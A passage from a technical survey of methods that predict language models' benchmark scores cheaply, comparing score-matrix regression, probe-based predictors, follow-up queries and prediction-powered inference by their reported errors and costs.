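The median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points. It fell to 3.93 points with five benchmarks as inputs, though those five were chosen for their performance on the same data. In a more realistic test on 27 newly released models, with five known scores each and only older data for fitting, the median error was 4.83 points.

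Part of the error comes from the public scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the evaluation software can shift a score by more than five points. BenchPress estimates what a developer or leaderboard would probably report, which may differ from the result of a controlled run.

A privately fine-tuned model has no public scores, so its developer would have to run a few benchmarks first. The two-number approximation may also fail if fine-tuning has improved only one of a model's skills. To predict scores on a company's private benchmark, BenchPress first needs several other models' scores on that benchmark.

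*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agentic benchmarks, where a probe that reads only the opening prompt has the least information to predict from. It selects about 100 questions from 19 cheap benchmarks and fits a regression that predicts a model's score on the agentic benchmark from its results on those questions. On four agentic benchmarks, its average error was below four points and it ranked about 85% of model pairs correctly, at less than 1% of the cost of the full run.

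The experiment covered only 14 models, so some of the roughly 60,000 questions in the cheap benchmarks will match the agentic scores by chance. Song and colleagues reduced this risk by predicting each model's score with a predictor fitted on the other 13, but with only 14 test cases, the true error remains uncertain.

### Reading an expert's solution

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also avoid decoding, but they have the model read a worked solution along with the question. At each token of the solution, the model assigns probabilities to every possible next token. The researchers calculate ten statistics from these, such as whether the expert's actual token was the model's first choice, and average each one with eight sets of weights:

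Φ = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

Here mₜ is the statistic at token t and wₜ is its weight, which can be larger for rare tokens, for example. This gives 80 numbers per model and benchmark from a single pass over each solution.

The tests covered 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and six hard benchmarks, using solutions written by three strong open-weight models. A linear ranking model fitted on four of the benchmarks ranked the reasoning models on the other two with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Ranking them by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36, and the best single statistic, chosen in the same way, gave 0.54.

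The method needs no graded answers on the target benchmark, and its expert solutions don't have to be correct. It does need the model's token probabilities and some models' scores on other benchmarks. In this experiment, it ranks the models rather than estimating their scores. The models vary widely in size, which makes them easier to rank than several fine-tuned versions of the same model.

Worked solutions could reveal gains that the hidden states at the end of the question don't show. A fine-tuned model that makes fewer mistakes in each step may assign higher probabilities to the correct steps in a worked solution. Patel and colleagues did not test this on closely related versions of a model, but they found that their statistics follow smooth curves during training. They used the statistics to forecast accuracy at up to 18 times the compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

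### Asking the model about its answer

In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) present a method for models whose hidden states are not public. After the model answers, they ask it roughly 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" They then train a linear predictor on graded answers, using the probabilities of "yes" as inputs. If a provider doesn't reveal these probabilities, repeated sampling can estimate them.

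On GSM8K, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for GPT-4o mini. On CodeContests programming problems, it had 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.79 for GPT-4o mini. For open-weight Llama 3 models, it often did better than a linear probe on hidden states, especially on open-ended questions. This may be partly because 50 inputs are easier to fit than thousands of hidden-state components. The follow-up questions are also about an answer the model has already written, which isn't available to an input-only probe.

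The method can't replace a probe for estimating scores with little compute, because the model must first generate every answer and the follow-up questions require more compute still. These questions can save money only where grading is expensive, such as when experts must check each answer by hand.

### Requirements and reported errors

The studies used different models and benchmarks, so small differences between the errors in this table mean little.

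| Method | Access to the new model | Other data | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Text answers | None | 4.8 points with 50 questions |
| Sample with regression | Text answers | Other models' results on every question | 2.9 points, or 13.6 for stronger models |
| Stored answers | Text answers, ungraded | Other models' answers and scores | 1.9 to 8.2 points with 16 questions |
| BenchPress | None if some scores are public | Scores of many models on many benchmarks | 4.6 points (median) |
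| PACE | Answers to about 100 cheap questions | Other models' results on both kinds of benchmark | Under 4 points |
| Expert solutions | Token probabilities | Solutions, and some models' scores | Order only, rank correlation 0.81 |
| Follow-up questions | All answers, plus "yes" probabilities | Graded answers | Single questions only, AUROC 0.68 to 0.79 |
| Hidden-state probe | Hidden states | Graded answers to training questions | 1.8 points on one checkpoint, up to 16.3 after damage |

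### Combining predictions with a sample

An evaluator can use a probe and a random sample together. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general way to combine a few measurements with predictions for many more cases. The method gives valid confidence intervals however bad the predictor is, and better predictions make the intervals narrower.

For a benchmark score, the simplest version is the correction already described for frozen probes. With predictions ŷ for all m questions and grades y for a random sample of n, it gives

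Ŝ = (sum of ŷᵢ over all questions) / m + (sum of yᵢ − ŷᵢ over the sample) / n

The first term has no sampling error because it covers every question. If the sample is a small part of the benchmark, the variance of the estimate is therefore Var(y − ŷ)/n, compared with Var(y)/n for the plain average of the n grades. A calibrated predictor has a mean error of zero, so Var(y − ŷ) is its mean squared error, and the ratio of the two variances is

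Var(y − ŷ) / Var(y) = SSE / SST = 1 − R²

Here R² measures how well the predictor explains differences between questions for one model. An R² of 0.3 reduces the variance by 30%, so about 70 decoded answers with predictions give as precise an estimate as 100 without them.

A constant error in the predictions does no harm, because the method measures it on the sample and subtracts it, but predictions on the wrong scale can add noise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to automatic measures of text quality, therefore multiplies every prediction by an adjustable factor λ. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. With the best value of λ, the variance ratio is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between predictions and grades, so the ratio can never exceed 1.

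The probe should not be trained on the grades in the sample, since its errors on those questions would then be unusually small. The questions also have to be a random sample, not the ones that are easiest to grade.

Liu and colleagues don't report R² across questions, but their squared errors allow a rough estimate. The loss baseline predicted little better than a constant, so its error of 0.150 should be close to the variance of the labels. The multi-layer probe's error of 0.105 then gives an R² of about 0.3. Single graded answers are noisier than these labels, which were averages of eight answers. Their variance can be up to 0.25, which would lower R² to about 0.2.

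The saving must also pay for the reading pass, which takes as long as decoding m/f answers. If an evaluator would otherwise decode n answers, the predictions save R² × n of them, so reading is worthwhile only if

n > m / (f × R²)

With an R² of 0.3, the threshold is about 3,700 of the 17,500 questions for the base model, but only about 250 for Think. If the evaluator also counts Think's preparation time, spread over 50 evaluations, Think's threshold rises to more than 10,000.

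The predictions can come from other models' results instead of a probe. The method in the last row of the earlier table of errors does this, and its formula is algebraically the same as the one above. With 50 questions, it reduced the average error by 30% for similar models, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.5. For stronger models, the reduction was 13%, or an R² of about 0.24. It was still more accurate than the plain sample on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, while regression without the correction failed badly.

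Several recent papers on model evaluation build on prediction-powered inference, including *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) and *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026). The second cites work that traces the method to the "difference estimator" of survey sampling.

A probe may not reduce the number of answers to decode when the evaluator compares two fine-tuned versions of a model. The two versions in the RepCore example disagree on 10% of the questions. If both answer the same 1,120 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is only about 0.9 points. Predictions can reduce this error further only if they indicate which questions the versions disagree on. If a probe detects only question difficulty, its predictions for the two versions cancel out, and the evaluator has to decode as many answers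 as without it.
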